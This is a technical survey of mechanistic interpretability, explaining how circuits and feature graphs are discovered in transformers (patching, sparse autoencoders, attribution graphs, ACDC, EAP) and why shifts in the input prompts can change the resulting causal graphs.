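# Causal feature graphs in neural networks and how small changes in the inputs alter them

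## Features, causal graphs and input distributions

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal parts. One of its main products is the circuit, a small subgraph of a network's computation that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. To find a circuit, researchers run the network on a set of prompts, alter its internal connections and keep those whose alteration changes the output most. Using a new sample of prompts, rewording them or changing how common their words are can yield a different graph for the same network.

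Such a difference has at least two possible causes. The network may compute its answer differently on the new inputs, or the computation may be the same and only the estimate of it may have changed. Anyone who wants to rely on a circuit for inputs it wasn't tested on needs to know which is the case.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. At each token position, the network maintains a vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and its place in the sequence. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their output back into it. An attention head weights the earlier positions and copies a transformed version of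 their content to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block transforms what has accumulated at a single position. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits.

Every component adds to the same stream, so the input of each component is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. A transformer is therefore easy to draw as a graph, with the heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the largest model in this line of research, has on the order of a million. A circuit usually retains at most a few per cent of a model's edges.

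### One prompt, one counterfactual, one edge

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, fixed wordings that a program fills with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

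Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads respond to the fact that "John" occurs twice and write the position of the repetition into the stream. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Other heads make the correct answer less likely, and backup heads take over when the usual name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks, so their circuit covers only attention heads.

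The evidence for such a story comes from patching. A researcher needs the clean prompt above and a counterfactual prompt, also called the corrupted input, which removes the cue under study. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". No name now occurs twice, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, which are the values each component outputs. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt again with one replacement.

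Take the edge from head 6 in layer 8, an S-inhibition head, to head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. Call the sender u and the receiver v. In the patched run

input to v = (sum of the clean outputs of all other earlier components) + (the output of u on the counterfactual prompt).

Every other component still receives the clean output of u, so only this connection carries the information from the "Sally" sentence. For illustration, suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt and 3.0 after the patch. The edge score is then 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6. When Wang and colleagues patched paths of this kind, from four S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell.

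In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every head of GPT-2 small over 1,000 prompt pairs. Patching the name mover in layer 9, which supposedly contributes most to the correct answer, lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 on average. Patching head 7 in layer 10, one of the heads that oppose the correct answer, raised it by 1.25. In the reverse experiment, inserting the same name mover's clean output into a run on the counterfactual prompt raised the difference by 2.58. A patching score therefore measures what a component contributes given the state of everything else in the model, not a fixed property of the component.

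To obtain a circuit, researchers average each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keep the highest-scoring edges. Several algorithms do this, and some only approximate the patching effect to save computation.

### Learned features as nodes

Heads and MLP blocks are convenient nodes because the architecture already defines them. They are not ideal for explanation because one component can be polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in several unrelated tasks. We learn little from finding that an MLP block matters for a sentence if the same block also matters for dates, plurals and French.

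Many researchers therefore prefer features as nodes. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a describable property of the input, for instance that the subject of the sentence is plural. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, obtained features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

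x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Here x is the activation, each vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength on this input (zero for most features), b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The coefficients fᵢ(x) and the error term become nodes in the graph, and a circuit with such nodes is a feature graph. Patching works on these nodes as before.

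In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on matching verbs to subjects. When the nodes were individual neurons, explaining half of that performance took about 1,500. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because some nodes in the smaller set are error terms, each of which combines everything the dictionary missed at one place. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

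It has also become less clear that SAE features are the right units. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well different units pick out the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. That test does not concern graphs directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a feature graph is more accurate than a graph of heads. Most existing measurements concern heads and MLP blocks, and feature graphs may respond differently to new inputs.

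### Faithfulness and overlap

Two numbers recur in nearly every study of circuits, and they measure very different things.

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is patched. Let m be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries counterfactual activations. The usual formula is

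f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

If the full model scores 3.6, the empty circuit 0.1 and the circuit 2.9, then f = (2.9 − 0.1)/(3.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues instead used the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, which was 0.46, and concluded that their 26 heads achieve 87% of the model's performance. f can exceed 1, since a circuit that omits heads that lower the correct answer's score may outperform the model, and it can also be negative.

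Faithfulness has to be measured on the whole circuit, because the scores of individual parts do not sum to the total effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas patching only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by about 4.75. The other heads slightly raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is patched.

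The Jaccard index compares two circuits with each other and ignores what either of them does. It divides the edges that the circuits share by all the edges that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose two samples of prompts yield circuits of six edges each, and the second circuit has one edge replaced with a new one. The circuits share five of their seven distinct edges, so their Jaccard index J is 5/7, or about 0.71. With two edges replaced, J falls to 4/8, or 0.5. In general, replacing k edges in a circuit of n edges gives J = (n − k)/(n + k), so a single replacement lowers J by about 0.29 in a circuit of six edges but by only about 0.002 in a circuit of a thousand.

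Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges have an expected overlap index of about 0.026, so an overlap of 0.5 between circuits of that size is far above chance. Nodes overlap more by chance because there are far fewer of them to choose from. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small and found a node overlap of at least about 0.25 for every pair, while the edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

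The index also gives every edge the same weight. In many circuits the edge from the input to the first MLP block is indispensable, but losing it changes the index no more than losing an edge that has almost no effect.

### Where the inputs enter the graph

An input distribution specifies which prompts can occur and how often. It affects circuit discovery at several points, only one of which is obvious.

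A causal graph depends on the set of prompts over which researchers average. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrate this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A circuit found on addition problems had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. About 15% of its edges were shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit. The graph therefore reflected the mix of tasks in the dataset, which was not apparent from its high faithfulness.

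The choice of counterfactual matters as much. Mueller and colleagues say that it largely defines the task, and their benchmark lists eight counterfactuals for a single IOI sentence. They keep the pairing of prompts and counterfactuals fixed so that results stay comparable, as does a later competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). In the work of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, changing the counterfactual changed how heads ranked, even though the clean sentences were of the same kind throughout. One head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small ranked second among all the model's heads when the counterfactual contained three unrelated names. When the counterfactual only swapped the two names, that head and three others of its type dropped out of the top 26. These heads help to detect the repeated name, and a swap leaves a repeated name in both prompts,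 so patching reveals much less about them.

Ablation replaces the activations outside the circuit with other values. In patching, these values come from the counterfactual prompt. In mean ablation, they are averages over a reference set, which is another choice of distribution. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, and the ablated heads would have kept supplying part of the answer. Wang and colleagues also computed the averages separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

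Feature graphs have all of these dependencies and also depend on the text used to train the SAE. They may also be more sensitive to vocabulary. Marks and colleagues observed that the early layers mostly handle specific tokens, and saw no reason to expect those parts of a circuit to carry over to sentences with different words. They therefore measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards.

### Shifts from mild to strong

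Studies vary greatly in how much they change the inputs. The table orders these changes by how much of the original set-up they keep, with an example for the IOI task.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New sample | The random words in the templates | Other names, drawn by the same program |
| Rewording | The template, while the task stays the same | "After Mary and John spent some time at the store, John offered an apple to" |
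| Other word frequencies | How common the inserted words are | Rare names in place of "Mary" and "John" |
| Task variant | The number or kind of items to tell apart | Three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" |
| Out-of-distribution data | A pattern absent from the discovery prompts and their counterfactuals | An extra sentence that repeats "Mary" as well |

The order is rough, especially in the middle. Rare names may disturb a model more than a new template does. IOI datasets normally require each name to be a single token, which limits how rare the names can be, since rare names tend to consist of several tokens. The distinction between a rewording and a task variant is also unclear. Rai and colleagues class the passive sentence "John was given a drink by" as a change of syntax. The answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver instead of the recipient.

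In the strongest cases, the model's own behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A control sentence about John did no harm. They designed the attack from their knowledge of the circuit, so its success is some evidence for the circuit, but they left open what the circuit itself does on these sentences.

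### A new graph or a failing graph

When the inputs change, discovery may return a different graph, and a graph found earlier may stop working. These two effects are easy to confuse. Researchers can check for the first by repeating discovery on the new inputs and comparing the two graphs with the Jaccard index. The second requires a transfer test, in which they keep the original circuit fixed and measure its faithfulness on the new inputs.

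The overlap between two circuits does not always indicate how well each performs the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. No measure of overlap could have predicted this difference, because overlap is the same in both directions. Size probably explains part of the difference, as the category circuit was much larger.

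Rai and colleagues measured edge overlap and circuit transfer in 136 pairs of variants of the same task, using three models of up to 8 billion parameters. They counted a transfer as failed only when the loss of faithfulness was larger than sampling noise would explain. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one of them did, and in 7 neither did. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for pairs where transfer failed in both directions. A circuit with an edge overlap of about one half may therefore transfer to the other variant or fail to.

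A transfer test compares the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer, so a circuit that is wrong on exactly the inputs where the model is wrong counts as faithful. This is the right standard for an explanation of the model. A drop in the model's accuracy on new inputs, like the one Wang and colleagues produced with the extra sentence about Mary, is therefore not by itself evidence that the circuit has failed.

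## How causal graphs of features and components are built

Discovery methods differ in how they score nodes and edges and how they decide which to keep. The choice of prompts affects nearly every step, but it affects graphs of learned features differently from graphs of attention heads and MLP blocks.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues obtained their features by training a separate SAE on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Training penalised the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most coefficients to zero. The decomposition includes the error term, so every activation keeps its exact value, and using the coefficients as nodes does not change the model's output.

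The score of a node is its indirect effect, which is the patching score of the previous section with the opposite sign. For a node a, a metric m and a pair of prompts,

IE(m; a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean).

The expression do(a = a_patch) means setting the activation a to a_patch, its value on the counterfactual prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the clean prompt is "The teacher", the counterfactual is "The teachers", and m = log P("are") − log P("is"). Suppose m is −2.0 on the clean prompt and rises to −1.4 when a plural feature is set to its value on "The teachers". The indirect effect is then −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6.

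A feature with the same value on both prompts scores exactly zero. For example, "teacher" and "teachers" probably activate a feature for occupations about equally, so that feature would be missing from the graph even if the model uses it.

Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, and a model with SAEs attached has far too many nodes for that. A first-order approximation uses a gradient instead:

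IE(m; a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean).

Here ∇ₐm is the slope of the metric with respect to a, taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the estimate for all nodes at once. The estimate is accurate as long as the slope stays roughly constant between a_clean and a_patch. According to Marks and colleagues, this works well for most nodes but underestimates the effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which takes the slope at ten points between a_patch and a_clean. This is slower because nodes in successive layers need separate calculations, but it was practical because their model was so small.

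Edges get a similar score. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d,

IE(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean).

From right to left, the terms describe how far u moves between the two prompts, how much that moves d, and how much the change in d moves the metric. One layer's residual stream influences the next partly through the attention and MLP outputs in between. Those routes have their own edges, so Marks and colleagues subtract the influence that passes through them to avoid counting it twice.

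The steps above use a single pair of prompts. The graph for a whole task keeps the nodes whose average score over the dataset exceeds a threshold T_N in absolute value, and edges are selected the same way with a threshold T_E. Because the thresholds apply to averages, the composition of the dataset affects which nodes and edges are kept. For example, a feature with an effect of 0.6 on a quarter of the prompts and none on the rest has an average of 0.15, which passes a threshold of 0.1. If those prompts make up only a tenth of the dataset, the average falls to 0.06 and the feature is dropped, even though the model processes each prompt as before.

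With a threshold of 0.1, Marks and colleagues obtained an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". The circuit has two pathways. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Marks and colleagues set the threshold high to keep the number of nodes manageable for annotation by hand, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. A threshold chosen for readability can therefore leave out most of the behaviour.

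The method also works without counterfactual prompts if a_patch is set to zero. Marks and colleagues used this variant to remove a classifier's reliance on gender and to build circuits for thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in ordinary text. In one cluster, the model continues a sequence, for example by predicting "4" after a passage of the form "A3 … A". The circuit for this cluster contained both general succession features and narrower ones that respond to a specific repeated pattern, although the cluster had seemed at first to represent a single mechanism. A graph averaged over apparently uniform prompts can therefore be a union of several mechanisms, much as with the addition and box problems that Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed.

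### Scaling to in-context learning

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should continue with "slow".

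Kharlapenko and colleagues had to change the original procedure to make it work on these prompts. They sorted the tokens by their role in the prompt: instruction, input, arrow, output, line break or none of these. They made one node for each pair of a feature and a role, and combined the feature's effects over all tokens with that role. They also changed the metric to score every answer except the first, which made the features for the task stand out more. When they scored only the last answer, features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects on the earlier examples. They suspected either that the gradients had faded by the time they reached those examples or that copying mattered much more for the last answer than the task did.

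The resulting graphs contain two groups of features. Task-detection features respond to completed examples earlier in the prompt, and task-execution features act just before the answer. About 90% of the execution features' total activation fell on the arrows in the prompt. In ordinary text, the execution feature for antonyms responds to "and" in phrases like "hot and cold". Disabling the detection features disabled the execution features, which supports the existence of the edges between the two groups.

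This graph depends on how people decide which tokens count as equivalent and which answers to score, and other prompt formats would need a new set of roles. Kharlapenko and colleagues used transcoders instead of SAEs for the MLP blocks. Transcoders are also the basis of attribution graphs, the most prominent kind of feature graph for larger models.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published attribution graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

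An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Between the features before an MLP block and those after it lies the block's nonlinear computation, so the influence of one feature on another depends on everything else that enters the block. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse network that reads the input of an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's output, which means that its features can take the place of the block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

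a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of the MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

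Substituting the transcoder for all MLP blocks gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model can't explain the original if its top prediction differs half the time.

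They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to what the transcoder failed to reconstruct there. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each earlier token) and the normalisation denominators (which rescale the stream before a component reads it). The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but the error terms and frozen values are constants taken from one prompt and would be wrong on any other. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

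Freezing these quantities makes the interactions between features linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) sums over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The total input to a target, before its threshold applies, is simply the sum of its incoming edges. If a source has activation 4 and w is 0.25, it contributes 1.0; if the other edges add up to 1.5, the target receives 2.5. Features, input tokens and error terms can all be sources, while the targets are features and output logits. An edge compares the source's actual activation with zero, so attribution graphs need no counterfactual prompt. They avoid one of the choices on which sparse feature circuits depend, at the price of covering only a single prompt.

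About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs of every node sum to 1. If N is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the number of nodes from 55 to 236.

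In the last step, researchers manually group features into supernodes, because several features often play the same role on a given prompt. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to different uses of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so researchers group the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. A published diagram with a dozen boxes therefore partly reflects the researchers' judgement about what matters on that prompt.

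An attribution graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on the original. Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In it, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which together with features for capitals lead to "Austin". A second graph, for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", had the same form, with California features in place of the Texas ones. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than either graph alone, because they intervened on the original model and used features from one prompt to predict its answer to another.

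Researchers outside Anthropic can build such graphs with an open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, describe.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

The researchers who developed attribution graphs acknowledge that the graphs generalise little. Ameisen and colleagues write that circuit research aims for a graph whose units and edges are valid globally, but theirs is valid only locally. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and acknowledge that their selection is biased towards cases that suit their tools. For example, they found that the model had chosen a rhyme word before it began the line, but they found features for such planned words in only about half of the poems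 they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other poems or the transcoder had failed to capture the features.

Freezing the attention patterns also limits the graph, which records what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because certain heads attend to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the option labelled B. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year, because that step works through attention.

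A feature graph can also become uninformative on out-of-distribution inputs because of its dictionary, even if the model computes its answer in the usual way. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in which part of the text was scrambled and randomly capitalised. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They point out that the prompt is far from typical text and that the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity poorly on it.

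Attribution graphs are hard to compare across prompts, even on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Two graphs may therefore share few nodes even when the model does much the same thing on both prompts. Grouping features into supernodes by hand reduces this problem, but a Jaccard index calculated on supernodes would depend on who grouped the features.

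The replacement model may also produce the same activations as the original through different mechanisms. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. When they switched off single features in the original model, the size of the effect on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. The graphs therefore help predict how the original model behaves, though they are more reliable for nearby effects than for distant ones.

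In principle, a transcoder also allows a graph that does not depend on any prompt. The virtual weight V between two features measures how strongly the output of one matches the input that the other responds to, and it is the same for all inputs. In practice, many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, and these connections have no effect on anything the model does. Ameisen and colleagues filtered them out by weighting each connection by how often the two features co-occur:

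V′(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is an average over a body of text. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. However, the correction makes the graph dependent on a distribution of inputs again, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it changed the ranking of connections well beyond removing the spurious ones. They also tried restricting the graph to features active on two-digit addition, where most of the connections could be interpreted without such a correction.

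### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the best-known algorithm for finding graphs of attention heads and MLP blocks by direct patching.

ACDC needs a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. It starts with the complete graph G as the current circuit H and works backwards from the output. At every node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time by patching them with activations from the corrupted prompts. It removes an edge permanently if

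D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's and is zero when they are identical. Conmy and colleagues average it over all prompts. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.050. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.054, the increase of 0.004 is below τ, so the edge is removed and 0.054 becomes the new baseline. If removing the next edge would raise it to 0.070, the increase of 0.016 exceeds τ, so the edge stays.

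ACDC decides whether to keep each edge by intervening on the model while the edges it has already removed stay patched. The result can therefore depend on the order in which it visits the edges, as Conmy and colleagues observed in one experiment. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

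Conmy and colleagues concluded that all the methods they compared, including ACDC, were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. The clearest case involved two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC performed poorly on both when it patched with activations from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. Zeros are not generally the better choice, since they can push a model into states that never occur on real inputs. However, these results show that the replacement values alone can cause an algorithm to return the wrong graph.

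### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model anew for every edge it tests, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for models with a million edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient approximation of the previous sections to all edges at once. For an edge from u to v, with L as the loss (for instance, the negative of the logit difference),

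score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇ᵥL.

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. Syed and colleagues average the scores over prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the largest absolute values. Every dataset therefore yields a circuit of exactly k edges, whatever their scores, and an edge can drop out simply because others now score higher.

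EAP approximates patching only roughly. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of Python functions, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching scores, and on average EAP estimated effects to be about twice their actual size. It still matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these reference circuits are imperfect, so the comparison does not prove that EAP finds the more accurate graph. They recommend using EAP to narrow down the edges and then running ACDC on those that remain.

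EAP fails completely where the gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients:

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m.

The vectors e and e′ are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG averages the gradient over m blends of the two, whereas EAP uses only the gradient on the clean prompt. For example, suppose the loss depends on a single activation z as L(z) = max(0, 1 − z), with z = 2 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The slope at z = 2 is 0, so EAP gives a score of 0. With m = 5, EAP-IG takes the slope at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.4 and the score is (0 − 2) · (−0.4) = 0.8.

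Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so EAP-IG remains fast. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as a metric. EAP can't, because the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, its minimum, where all gradients vanish. Blending the two prompts requires them to have the same number of tokens, which is easy with templates but hard with natural text.

Hanna and colleagues selected edges with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the edges with the highest absolute scores. They then removed nodes with no remaining inputs or outputs. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits, though circuits based on exact patching scores sometimes did better than both.

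That record may not extend to larger models or very small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC at the same number of edges. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits retained only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC. The comparison somewhat favours ACDC, because ACDC determined the circuit size and EAP-IG might have needed more edges. But the gap is so large that the two algorithms must often select different graphs from the same prompts. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference between two graphs to the inputs only if they keep the algorithm, threshold and circuit size fixed.

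### Edges at particular positions

A head can do different things at different places in a sentence. In the IOI circuit, some heads matter at the second "John" and others at the last word. Most automated studies still treat a connection as a single edge wherever it operates. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, ACDC makes one decision per edge and applies it at all token positions. Position-aware discovery, for which the paper cites Haklay and colleagues (2025), makes a separate decision for each edge at every position.

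Merging positions can hide an edge. If an edge raises the logit difference by 0.3 at one position and lowers it by 0.3 at another, the two scores add up to zero. Separating positions avoids this, but only makes sense if a position means the same thing in every prompt. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes when their data come from templates, and sum its effects over positions when they use natural text. The token roles of Kharlapenko and colleagues are a compromise between separating and merging positions. A position-aware graph is more precise but more closely tied to its template. Adding a single word to the prompt shifts all later positions, so researchers must match up the positions before they can compare the new graph with the old one.

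| Method | Nodes | Prompts per graph | Effects | How edges are selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features and error terms | Many, usually in pairs | Approximate (gradients) | Average effect above a threshold, after a similar threshold for nodes |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features, error terms, input tokens, output logits | One | Exact for the local replacement model, approximate for the original | Share of the total influence on the output, then grouping of nodes by hand |
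| ACDC | Heads and MLP blocks | Many pairs | Exact (patching), but dependent on the order of removal | Removal if the KL divergence rises by less than τ |
| EAP | Heads and MLP blocks | Many pairs | Approximate (gradient on the clean prompt) | The k highest absolute scores |
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | Many pairs | Approximate (average gradient over blended prompts) | Greedy search or the highest absolute scores |

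## Why a small change in the inputs can change the graph

Changing the prompts doesn't change a network's weights, so every attention head and MLP block still applies the same function to its input. The graph can still change because it depends on average effects and on a rule for selecting edges, which can give a different result for at least five reasons. Only one of these, a mixture of mechanisms, requires the network to handle different inputs in different ways.

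### Average effects and populations of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem of estimation. They write S(e, x, x_corr) for the patching score of an edge or node e on a clean prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x_corr, with the same sign as the indirect effect in the previous section. The examples below use a loss as the metric, so useful edges have positive scores. A discovery method tries to estimate the mean of these scores,

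μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)],

where E is the average over all the prompt pairs for which researchers want to explain the behaviour. In practice they have only a sample of these pairs and select edges by their sample means.

μ_e is therefore a fact about a network and a population of prompts together. In the same way, the average effect of a drug can differ between young and old patients even though the drug is the same. The selection rule then turns a gradual difference into a yes or a no. If an edge's average effect falls from 0.101 to 0.099, almost nothing has happened, but with a threshold of 0.1 the edge disappears from the graph.

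Researchers who study causes in the outside world usually expect their graphs to be more stable than this. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, write the joint distribution of d variables as a product of mechanisms,

P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | PA₁) · … · P(X_d | PA_d),

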